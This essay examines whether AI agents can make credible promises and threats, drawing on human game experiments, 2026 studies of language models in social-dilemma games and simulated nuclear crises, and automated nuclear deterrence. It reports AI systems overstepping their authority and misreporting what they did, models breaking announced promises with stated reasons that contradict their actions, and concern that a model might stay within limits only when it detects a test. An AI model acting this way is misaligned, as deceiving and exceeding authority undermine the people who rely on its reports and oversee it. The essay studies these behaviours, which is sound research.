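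An agent's inaccurate accounts of its actions weaken a principal's promises further. A company that knows its agent has overstepped can apologise, pay compensation or undo the damage. But if the agent falsely reports that all went well, the company will pass this on in good faith.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised acts. Similarly, a persistent agent is more likely to keep a difficult promise but may exceed its authority to do so.

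A principal may also promise to stop an agent that misbehaves, but a fast agent could break many promises before the principal stops it. Mint describes a separate incident on 20 September, in which a different OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training, although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later.

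The Astra case also shows the value of testing, because OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model. Few employers can examine a new employee so thoroughly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and use training that rewards the correct behavior. This may fix the problem, but a model that can recognise tests might instead learn to stay within its limits only when it detects one.

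Employers have always had to take responsibility for people who may disobey them, and one of their remedies also works for AI. The trading company can promise to refund the difference if its agent raises the price. The manufacturer then only has to trust that the company will pay, provided that the agent doesn't control the money.

Clifton raised the related question of whether people could make commitments on behalf of an AI system that learns by imitating them. They could say how they would act themselves, but the promise would be reliable only if the system imitated them accurately in the situation the promise covered, and it might never have seen them face that situation.

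### Will AI systems become easier to read?

Leskelä conjectures that opacity could be temporary. Early advanced systems might be far more capable than humans but poor at making commitments, because they would be as messy inside as human brains. They or their successors might later redesign themselves to be readable, since a readable agent could make deals that an opaque one could not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two agents that could trust each other would each get 3 instead of 1, so each could gain up to 2 per deal by becoming readable.

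She has several doubts about this. A readable design may be less capable, which would matter in a competitive world. A simpler design might not be easier to read, because an agent could implement the same basic principles in many different ways. Dividing an agent into parts that others can check separately may not help much, since it could use trustworthy parts for underhanded purposes. And if one agent is much more capable than another, even in a single field, it may be able to hide its intentions from the weaker one despite the redesign.

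Clifton considered the possibility that AI systems will instead become harder for their overseers to understand. He asked whether such agents would want to make commitments early, while their overseers could still understand them well enough to believe them. But an early commitment would have to hold as the agent changed, and the overseers might later be unable to tell whether it had.

Leskelä also expects inspection to help promises more than threats. Someone who may gain from a deal has a reason to take the trouble to check that the other side will keep it. The target of a threat has much less reason to help prove that the threat is real. In the threat game above, a target that declined to inspect the threatener would still doubt the threat and might refuse the demand. A threatener that had bound itself to punish refusal would then have to do so and lose 0.5. Leskelä therefore thinks that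 threats are better suited to devices so simple that their workings are obvious from outside.

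## Do today's language models keep their word?

Nobody can yet tell from a model's weights whether it means a promise, but researchers can give a model the chance to break its word and see what it does. Several did this in 2026, using simple games and simulated nuclear crises. Their figures mean little without a human comparison, because people break promises too.

### How often people keep promises

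In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had strangers play a game for money. The first player could take $5 for each of them or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could take $14 and leave the first player with nothing, or take $10 and give the first player a five-in-six chance of $12.

Without messages, about 44% of second players made the generous choice. When they could first send a written message, 67% made it, and 18 of the 24 who promised to be generous kept their promise. The messages did not change the payoffs, so a player who cared only about money would have taken the $14 in either case.

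Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) tested whether people keep promises because they hate to disappoint someone or because they gave their word. After pairs of players had exchanged messages, Vanberg gave some players a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Players were less generous to these new partners than to partners they had made a promise to, although they thought both groups expected about the same. Giving one's word therefore seems to matter in itself.

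David Sally's 1995 review of social dilemma experiments from 1958 to 1992 found that discussion also helps groups, raising cooperation by 40 percentage points or more. But in a later experiment, Charness and Dufwenberg found that a ready-made promise had much less effect than a message people wrote themselves.

### Announcements in six games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in six games, each in groups of three, four and five players. A model read the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made, and the other players' announcements, then chose its action privately. It played each game once, with no penalty for breaking its word.

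The table gives the average share of cases in which the models' actions differed from their announcements. The last column shows how often this would happen if a model's actions did not depend on its announcements.

| Game | Choice | Payoff | Broken | If ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0. Others get 1 if anyone volunteers and lose 5 if nobody does | 38% | 50% |
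| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment of the dish minus an equal share of the bill | 51% | 50% |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go, and otherwise loses 5. Staying pays 0 | 67% | 50% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Players keep their catch, but all get nothing if the total exceeds 3 per player | 68% | 83% |
| Public Goods | Give 0 to 5 tokens | The pool grows by half and everyone shares it equally | 55% | 83% |
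| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice one's own | 61% | 83% |

Overall, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 68.2%, and Qwen3-30B the lowest, at 29.4%. Group size made almost no difference.

### What the percentage counts

Some of the broken announcements helped the other players. Suppose three players share the lake in the Tragedy of the Commons. The model has announced that it will catch 2 fish, and each of the others has announced 4. If everyone keeps their word, the total is 10, which is above the limit of 9, and nobody gets anything. If the model catches only 1 fish instead, the total stays within the limit and the model earns 1. The others benefit too, but this still counts as a broken promise.

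Shi and colleagues therefore sorted the broken promises by whether breaking them helped the model and whether it hurt the group, assuming the other players did what they had announced. For each type, they calculated how often the models broke their word that way when they had the chance.

| Type | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Not worse off | 72.9% |
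| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | Not better off | 19.3% |

Selfish breaks most closely resemble the betrayals in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment. In Public Goods with three players, if all announce that they will give 5 tokens and keep their word, each ends with 7.5. If one player gives nothing instead, that player ends with 10 and the others with 5 each. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke their word in about 83% of Public Goods cases, the rate expected if they always gave nothing, regardless of what they had announced. Qwen3-30B, from the same company as Qwen3-235B, kept all its Public Goods announcements.

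The 56.6% and the quarter of human promises that failed in the 2006 experiment measure different things. The human players chose whether to make a promise, and those who did always promised something generous. The researchers assigned the models' announcements and covered every possible combination, including many that no sensible player would make, such as a promise to stay home from an empty bar or to put no effort into a shared project.

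Under this design, any player who just picks a good action will have a high break rate. A player who ignores its announcement will match it half the time with two options and one time in six with six options. Across the six games, that comes to a break rate of 66.7%, which was also GPT-5-mini's rate in groups of every size. GPT-5-mini apparently treated its announcement as irrelevant. The models as a group did slightly better. In the games with six options, they broke their word about 61% of the time, compared with the 83% expected from a player who ignores its announcement, so the announcements had some effect on their choices.

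Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. They argue that a model that breaks assigned promises would probably also break its own. Vanberg's experiment is a reason to doubt this, because people felt more bound by their own promises than by somebody else's, and a model that reads "You publicly announced" in its instructions has not chosen to promise anything. Shi and colleagues also told each model to maximise its payout, without mentioning honesty. Many people might break an assigned promise under the same instructions.

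### Promises that went unmentioned

The models also gave brief reasons for their choices, and Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, grade these reasons in 20,428 cases of broken promises. Reasons that did not mention the announcement got the lowest grade, and reasons that mentioned it but not the change of plan got the next lowest. Higher grades went to reasons that acknowledged the change, called it a lie or a broken promise, or discussed what the other players might do.

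In almost exactly half the cases, the model did not mention its announcement. GPT-5-nano, for example, announced a catch of 1 fish but took 5. Its stated reasons were that the lake could sustain this and that 5 was the maximum catch.

In Shi and colleagues' counts, only GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-30B usually failed to mention in their reasons that they were breaking a promise. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that most of the models broke promises without saying so.

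| Model | Broken promises whose reasons never mention the announcement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83% |
| GPT-5-nano | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19% |

If a model's explanation of its decision doesn't mention a promise, the promise may have played no part, or the explanation may have been too brief to include it. A model's stated reasons can also contradict its action. In one case, Qwen3-30B wrote that it should keep its commitment to catch no fish because catching any would violate its promise, and then caught 5. A reader who judged its sincerity from that explanation would have been wrong.

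Some of the models that mentioned their promises were frank about breaking them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would take no fish, then took 5, and justified this partly by noting that the rules had no way to enforce announcements. This is the standard game-theory view of cheap talk, which a model could have learned from a textbook. It is hard to say whether such a model is less trustworthy than one that breaks its word without comment, but a partner could at least try to answer its argument, for instance by adding a penalty for broken promises.

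### Ten rounds of promises

A second experiment let the models make their own promises. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose its real action after hearing all the announcements. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings carried over into the next round.

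The experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. When all five agents in a group were copies of one model, the models broke their announcements at these rates:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% | 62% | 66% |
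| Public Goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the six games. Claude did what it announced all 1,000 times in the Weakest Link but broke its word most of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama was the most reliable of the three models in the fishing game and the least reliable in the other five.

The payoffs explain part of this. In the Weakest Link, a player who promises full effort earns less by doing less if everyone else keeps their word, so players have little incentive to break the promise. Claude's agents all promised full effort, delivered it, and earned the maximum of 5 in every round. But GPT-5.2 faced the same payoffs and earned only 0.62 on average, so the payoffs are not the whole explanation.

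In about four fifths of the broken promises, the agent had privately planned one action and announced another. The exceptions were GPT-5.2 and Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 in El Farol, and Llama in the Tragedy of the Commons. In these cases, most broken promises came from agents that announced the action they had planned, then chose a different one after hearing the others.

The prompt may have encouraged agents to plan breaches, which sound worse than changes of mind. Each agent had to state what it planned to do and then, in answer to a separate question, what it would say in public. It was also told that the plan and the final choice were private. A person given the same prompt might well plan a breach too. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action.

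### Honest about not cooperating

If all five diners order the cheap dish, they get 3 each, and if all order the expensive one, they get 2 each. But if only one orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order.

GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke nearly all their announcements in this game, but in opposite directions. GPT-5.2's agents usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so everyone ended up with 2. Llama's agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so nearly everyone got 3, and their groups did better than the honest ones.

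Llama almost never did what it announced, so its credibility in the ordinary sense was close to zero. But a listener who knew its record could have predicted its order almost perfectly by expecting the opposite of what it announced. Llama was therefore more predictable in this game than Claude, which broke about a quarter of its announcements and left its listeners unsure which ones.

Claude and GPT-5.2 both became more honest in some games. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude agent broke its word, but in the second only 6% did. The average payoff stayed at 2 because the agents still ordered the expensive dish and had only stopped saying they wouldn't.

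Something similar happened to GPT-5.2 in Public Goods. It broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, while its average payoff fell from 5.12 to 5.03. Each player ends up with exactly 5 when nobody gives anything, so GPT-5.2's agents had mostly become honest about giving nothing. Claude's agents also became more honest, but their payoff rose from 5 to 6.07. By the last round, they were giving a little over 2 of their 5 tokens on average.

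The trust ratings followed honesty more than generosity. When one Claude agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents, the average rating rose from about 1.3 to about 4 as the agents learned to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish, but their payoffs did not change. High trust among AI agents is poor evidence that they are cooperating, because they may be rating each other highly for being honest about refusing to cooperate.

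In human experiments, talking is valuable because it changes what people do. Charness and Dufwenberg measured this by comparing players who sent messages with players who could not. Neither study by Shi and colleagues included games without announcements, so they can't show whether being able to talk changed how much the models cooperated.

### When two models understand a promise differently

A promise can also fail because the listener takes it too seriously. Shi and colleagues had a single Llama agent play the Diner's Dilemma with four agents of another model. With four GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agent earned 0.82 a round and the others earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and the others earned 2.62. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

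The researchers attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the other two models treated them as non-binding. When the others announced the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it too, but they then ordered expensive dishes and Llama paid a fifth of the bill. The gap appeared in the first round and persisted.

Other results from the same experiment make this explanation less certain. Shi and colleagues measured how often each side's action matched the other side's announcements. In the groups where Llama announced first, it matched GPT-5.2's announcements 52% of the time, while GPT-5.2 matched Llama's 43% of the time. But Llama matched Claude's announcements only 55% of the time, while Claude matched Llama's 80% of the time. And when two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents.

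El Farol also produced large gaps, but for a different reason. The Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home. A single Claude agent playing with four Llamas earned 7.4 a round, while the Llamas earned almost nothing. Claude could do this by disbelieving their announcements and going to an empty bar.

People in the same culture usually agree on what counts as a promise. They understand, for example, that "I'll probably have the salad" is not one. Models from different companies may not share such conventions. Two firms whose agents negotiate with each other could avoid some misunderstandings by stating in advance which messages are binding, though the agents would still have to follow the rule. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether such explicit instructions would close the gaps.

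### Signals in a nuclear crisis

The games described so far had small, fixed payoffs. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns.

On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action at the same time. The options came from a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw only a description of each step, but Payne gave each step a number so he could compare what a model announced with what it did. For example, nuclear posturing counted as 175, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons as 450, and full nuclear war as 1,000.

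In Payne's game, Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled on 72% to 75% of turns, and Gemini did so on 50%. The similarity between the higher rates and the 75% of promises that Charness and Dufwenberg's players kept is a coincidence, because a signal in Payne's game could be a threat, a reassurance or a bluff, and it counted as kept only if the model then chose the same step on the ladder.

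The average also conceals a difference that matters more. Payne grouped Claude's turns by how far up the ladder it went.

| Level of action | Did what it signalled | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle, 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High, above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as Claude deliberately building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. In one game, Claude signalled nuclear posturing but then made a strategic nuclear threat, 675 points higher. Its explanation was that its position was catastrophic and that accepting the other side's gains would have consequences around the world.

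At the middle and high levels, Claude almost never did less than it had signalled, and it usually did more. An opponent could therefore rely on its signals as threats, but not as promises to go no further.

### What a record of small promises is worth

Claude's behaviour in the crisis games looks like an example of Leskelä's worry that an agent might be honest only while the stakes are low. Opponents rated Claude's recent signals "highly credible" 51% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5.2's (52%), and failed to adjust even though they had the record of Claude's earlier turns.

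However, the table does not prove that Claude became less honest as the stakes rose, because it sorts turns by what Claude did rather than by what it had signalled. Suppose a player signals 100 on every turn. On 80 turns out of 100 it does so, and on the other 20, chosen at random, it jumps to 300. In a table like Payne's, this player would look perfectly reliable at the low level and perfectly unreliable at the middle one, even though it had the same 20% chance of breaking its word on every turn.

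An opponent hears the signal and has to guess the action, so to judge Claude's credibility it would need to know how often Claude's actions exceeded its signals at each level. Claude's written reasoning suggests that it escalated on purpose, so Payne may well be right, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem. In games without a deadline, it signalled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its credibility did not help it, because opponents believed it would not fight back, took advantage of this and won every time.

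With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won 75% of its games. In one of them, it signalled 350 on turn 18 but acted at only 80. On turn 19 it signalled 725, a campaign of nuclear strikes, and chose that action. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it signalled, and had predicted a conventional attack. Payne's simulation then applied one of its random accidents and raised the action to full nuclear war.

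The final signal was accurate, but Gemini had reason, given GPT-5.2's record, not to expect such an attack. A known end also removes much of the reason to protect a reputation, since nobody can punish a breach after the last turn. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. Still, a partner who had watched GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have had no warning of the change.

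Accidents also made honesty harder to judge, as in the partnerships where each side receives only noisy evidence about the other. When the simulation escalated a player's action, that player knew it was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result, so an honest player could look like a liar. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and in some of them the model whose action had been escalated planned to benefit from looking reckless.

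Even a believed threat did not usually work. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other side moved down the ladder only 25% of the time. The models never chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. They kept fighting or, at most, fought less hard, whereas the target of a believed threat in the threat game gives in. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to concede, or that they may have treated every concession as ruinous for their reputation.

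A partner might hope that a company's models keep the same character from one version to the next, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a 2025 study, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with earlier models and found Google's ruthless, OpenAI's highly cooperative and Anthropic's flexible. Payne sees strong parallels with the crisis games. But the two Qwen models behaved quite differently from each other in Public Goods, and GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently with a deadline than without one.

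### What would a fair comparison need?

None of these experiments included people playing the same games under the same instructions, so none can show that models keep their word less often than humans. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and others that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. But the study compared levels of aggression, and an aggressive player can still do what it announced.

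The simplest fair test would repeat Charness and Dufwenberg's game, with and without messages, for three kinds of pair: two people, two models, and a person with a model. The most useful result would be how much the messages changed behaviour, because a model that is generous 80% of the time with or without a promise gives its partner no reason to care about the promise.

To compare models with people fairly, an experiment would need to give both the same goal. Shi and colleagues told their models to maximise their payout, whereas people in a laboratory bring their own ideas about fairness and honesty. An experimenter could tell people to maximise their payout too, or describe the game neutrally to the models and let them behave as they normally would. Both versions would be useful, since a company may also tell its negotiating agent to get the best price. If a model keeps promises under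 neutral instructions but breaks them when told to maximise profit, its partner has to worry about the instructions as well as the model.

Real stakes are harder to arrange. A person who breaks a promise in the 2006 game takes real money from a stranger, whereas nobody loses anything when a model orders the expensive dish. The model's training may also have taught it that bluffing is acceptable in games. The leaders in Payne's study destroyed imaginary cities, and he had assigned them personalities, including one he described to the models as unpredictable. In the Osaka bargaining experiment, people became much less willing to refuse the AI's offers when a person might receive its earnings. A similar arrangement would show whether models keep more promises when a person would lose money if they broke them. Models that recognise a test might still behave differently in real negotiations.

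Sample size is another problem. If people keep a promise 75% of the time and a model keeps it in 60% of runs, an experiment would need about 150 promises from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The 2006 result rests on 24 promises. Running a model 150 times is easy, but the runs are more like one person's repeated answers than the answers of 150 people. In the one-shot games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in 98% of repeated runs on average, and Qwen3-30B did so in only 69%. Shi and colleagues recorded only Qwen3-30B's most common answer in each case. A model that kept a promise in three runs out of five would therefore count as having kept it, although a partner who relied on that promise would lose two times in five.

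Any such result would also need repeating. Companies have already replaced the models in all three studies with newer ones, and the 0% and 97% in the table of repeated games came from one set of prompts. Shi and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates for systems in use. A firm that wants to know whether an agent will hold a price for twelve months would learn more by testing that agent on that promise. The test would use the instructions the agent will have in practice and include cases where the market price has risen enough to make keeping the promise expensive.

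## Is a threat more believable when a machine controls it?

A firm usually wants an agent that will do what the firm would do, but anyone who appoints an agent can sometimes gain by choosing one that will behave differently. Economists call this strategic delegation. In the threat game from the start, the target refuses because it knows that the threatener would lose 0.5 by punishing it. If the threatener hands the decision to someone who enjoys punishing, or to a program that punishes every refusal, the target loses 2 by refusing and only 1 by giving in, so it gives in.

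### Choosing an agent with different aims

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who decide how to pay their managers and then let the managers compete. If firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner does best by rewarding the manager for producing more than the profit-maximising amount. The rival sees that the manager will produce more, so it produces less.

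Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 40 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make.

| Who rewards extra output | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 and 10 | 100 and 100 |
| Only the first firm | 15 and 7.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 |
| Both | 12 and 12 | 72 and 72 |

The first firm gains 12.5 if it does this alone. But its rival has the same incentive, and when both do it, each earns less than if neither had. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete on price, owners instead make their managers less eager for extra sales, which keeps prices up.

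Delegation works here only because the rival can see how the owner pays the manager. If the contract were hidden and the rival kept producing 10, a manager who produced 15 would reduce the firm's profit from 100 to 75. The economist Michael Katz studied such hidden contracts in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991). In the threat game, the threatener loses nothing by secretly appointing a vengeful agent if the target already expects one and gives in. But a secret appointment gives the target no new reason to expect such an agent.

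The appointment must also be hard to reverse. After a refusal, the threatener would be 0.5 better off if it dismissed the agent, so the penalty for dismissal must be greater than 0.5.

Handing a threat to an AI agent is easy, but it may not make the threat more believable, since outsiders may not know the agent's instructions and its operator can rewrite them. In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä adds that a delegate that is as complex as its principal may be just as hard to read, even if its goals are different. The principal could train a delegate for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training. But carrying out the negotiated result might require a more general agent, which would again be hard to read.

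### The Soviet Perimeter system

The best-known real example is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the Soviet leadership. If it found none, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Some form of the system may still be active.

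Perimeter addressed a different doubt from the one in the threat game. An American planner might have been sure that Soviet leaders would want revenge but hoped to kill them before they could order it. Perimeter gave someone else the power to retaliate if they were killed.

That person could still decide not to launch. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a computer error and did not pass it on. A human in the chain makes retaliation less certain but can also prevent a war that a faulty sensor would otherwise start.

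Leskelä notes that the Soviet Union apparently told outsiders little about Perimeter. This made no sense if the aim was to deter them, because the system could not frighten an enemy that had never heard of it. But even a secret system could have helped Soviet leaders by giving them time to check a doubtful warning, since they knew that retaliation would follow even if they waited too long.

### An invasion of Estonia

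Schwartz and Horowitz argue that full automation would make nuclear threats more believable. Using nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is close to suicide, so opponents doubt that any leader would do it. A computer does not account for retaliation unless its designers program it to.

They tested the idea with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. The published article compares two forms of the warning. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the article, also reports results for a third, ambiguous form.

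| Type of threat | Putin's announcement |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Russia's early-warning systems could detect such an attack. He does not mention nuclear weapons |
| Explicit, under human control | Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe |
| Explicit, automated | The same, but AI systems will launch the weapon if they detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft |

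In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

The researchers surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. They told the first group that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They left this out of the later surveys because someone might be able to override a real system. Each member of the public read the ambiguous threat and one of the explicit ones, while the MPs read all three.

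The next table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of a nuclear attack if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to give in | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO does not cross the line | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

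In the 2023 survey, 20% of people who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other explicit threat. Among MPs, automation lowered support for crossing the line by about 9 percentage points, equivalent to roughly ten of the 117.

Schwartz and Horowitz call their evidence on automation "somewhat inconsistent". Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to MPs. It also made people more willing to give in, but only in two of the three surveys. They suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to an unprecedented machine.

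Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the 2023 survey, after the ambiguous threat, 35% of the public thought a nuclear attack was likely if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, 56% did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Among MPs, the expected chance of an attack was 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, so nearly all of the later rise came from naming nuclear weapons.

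Explicit threats also produced a backlash. The public saw Russia as more dangerous, became more willing to raise military spending significantly, and was less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automation did not clearly add to this backlash, perhaps because people were already too alarmed for their answers to change much. The researchers did not ask MPs these questions.

The expected risk of an accident complicates the result. A calculating target would compare the danger of crossing the line with the danger of staying out. In the 2023 survey, automation raised both by about the same amount, so it hardly changed how much safer people would be by complying. For MPs, crossing the line added about 12 points to the danger under human control and about 11 under automation. Yet both groups were more willing to give in under automation.

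Schelling's account of brinkmanship helps explain why fear of an accident might still make a target comply. In his example, two climbers are tied together, and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump is hard to believe, but the first climber can move towards the edge, which puts both at risk of a fall that neither would choose. The other may then give in so that the first will step back. This depends on the danger ending once the target complies, but an automated launch system might stay on.

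### Proving that the machine is on

In the survey's scenario, intelligence agencies had already confirmed that the system existed, but a real government would have to prove it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state would be unlikely to publish the program, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders also dislike giving up control, and a state that could benefit from an automated threat would have a reason to pretend it had one.

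However, partial belief may be enough when the threatened harm is very large. Suppose the target thinks there is a 30% chance that the machine is real. A real machine would certainly punish a refusal, but a human leader would do so only 5% of the time. The overall chance of punishment is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335. In the threat game, that is too low to make the target give in if punishment means a loss of 2, but more than enough if it means a loss of 10. Without the claim about the machine, the 5% chance would be too low in both cases.

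Schwartz and Horowitz think such a claim would be more convincing from a government losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his own army. A leader caught bluffing would have more trouble convincing people later. They found shifts in opinion of 9 to 13 points, which they call "meaningful but modest".

Proving that no such machine exists is just as hard. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes a 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch. The agreement is not binding, and Russia has made no similar pledge. Schwartz and Horowitz think that compliance with a formal treaty might be impossible to check, but they still favour one because a country would lose more by breaking the promise.

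### When the machine makes a mistake

After an accident, a government needs the other side to believe that it did not mean to attack. Automation can make this harder because security experts seem to forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, as Just Security reports. The Cato Institute's introduction to work by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg describes survey experiments in which either side's use of AI significantly affected the crisis decisions of American national security practitioners.

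To make its threat believable, a government may tell everyone that a machine will act without permission and that nobody can call it back. If the machine then fires because of a faulty sensor, the government has to persuade the victim that the launch was a mistake and that no more will follow. The better it has proved that it can't control the machine, the harder it is for the victim to believe that the launches will stop.

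AI leaders might not try to explain an accidental escalation. Such accidents happened on 46 turns in Payne's crisis games. The simulation prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none ever did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

Payne compares this to the known human error of explaining others' actions by their character rather than their circumstances. But a model whose opponent said nothing about an accident had little reason to suspect one. The silence is the more worrying finding, though announcing the accident might not have helped much, because a model that had escalated on purpose could have made the same excuse.

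### When both sides bind themselves

So far only one side has been able to bind itself. Suppose two AI systems are dividing a resource worth 1, and each can lock itself into demanding all of it. If both do, they fight and each loses 5.

| | Other side locks in | Other side stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Lock in** | −5, −5 | 1, 0 |
| **Stay flexible** | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If one side could commit to a demand first and prove it, the other would do best to stay flexible and settle for getting nothing. The danger comes when neither can see whether the other has committed. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If commitments take time to verify, both AIs may make one before either learns of the other's, like Schelling's letters crossing in the mail.

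The game above has an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. If the other side locks in with probability *x*, locking in yields 1 − 6*x* on average and staying flexible yields 0.5 − 0.5*x*. The two averages are equal when *x* is 1/11. The chance that both lock in is then 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121, or about 0.8%.

This low figure depends on each side judging the other correctly. Suppose each thinks the other will lock in only 5% of the time. Locking in then appears to be worth 0.70 and staying flexible 0.475, so both lock in and are certain to collide.

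Mistakes in the opposite direction don't cancel this out. Suppose each side is equally likely to estimate the other's probability of locking in as slightly below 1/11 or slightly above it. A side locks in if its estimate is too low and stays flexible if it is too high. If their errors are independent, both sides lock in a quarter of the time, about 30 times as often as in the equilibrium. AI systems from different developers, with little experience of each other, could easily make such errors.

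### DiGiovanni's bargaining model

Equilibrium analysis usually assumes that each side correctly predicts how the other will play. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) drops that assumption. Its model divides the interaction between two AI agents into two phases.

In the first phase, each agent decides how it will bargain later. At any moment it can do one of three things:

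- It can commit itself to some limit, such as never accepting less than half. It need not settle everything at once, and could instead hand its remaining decisions to a successor.
- It can open or close a channel through which it learns about the other agent's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to make commitments.

The first phase ends when each agent knows the other's complete bargaining procedure, which DiGiovanni calls a program. In the second phase, the agents state their demands and what each will do if they fail to agree. They then either agree on a split or lock in incompatible demands and carry out those plans.

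A program can respond to the other side's program. In DiGiovanni's example, one agent demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half.

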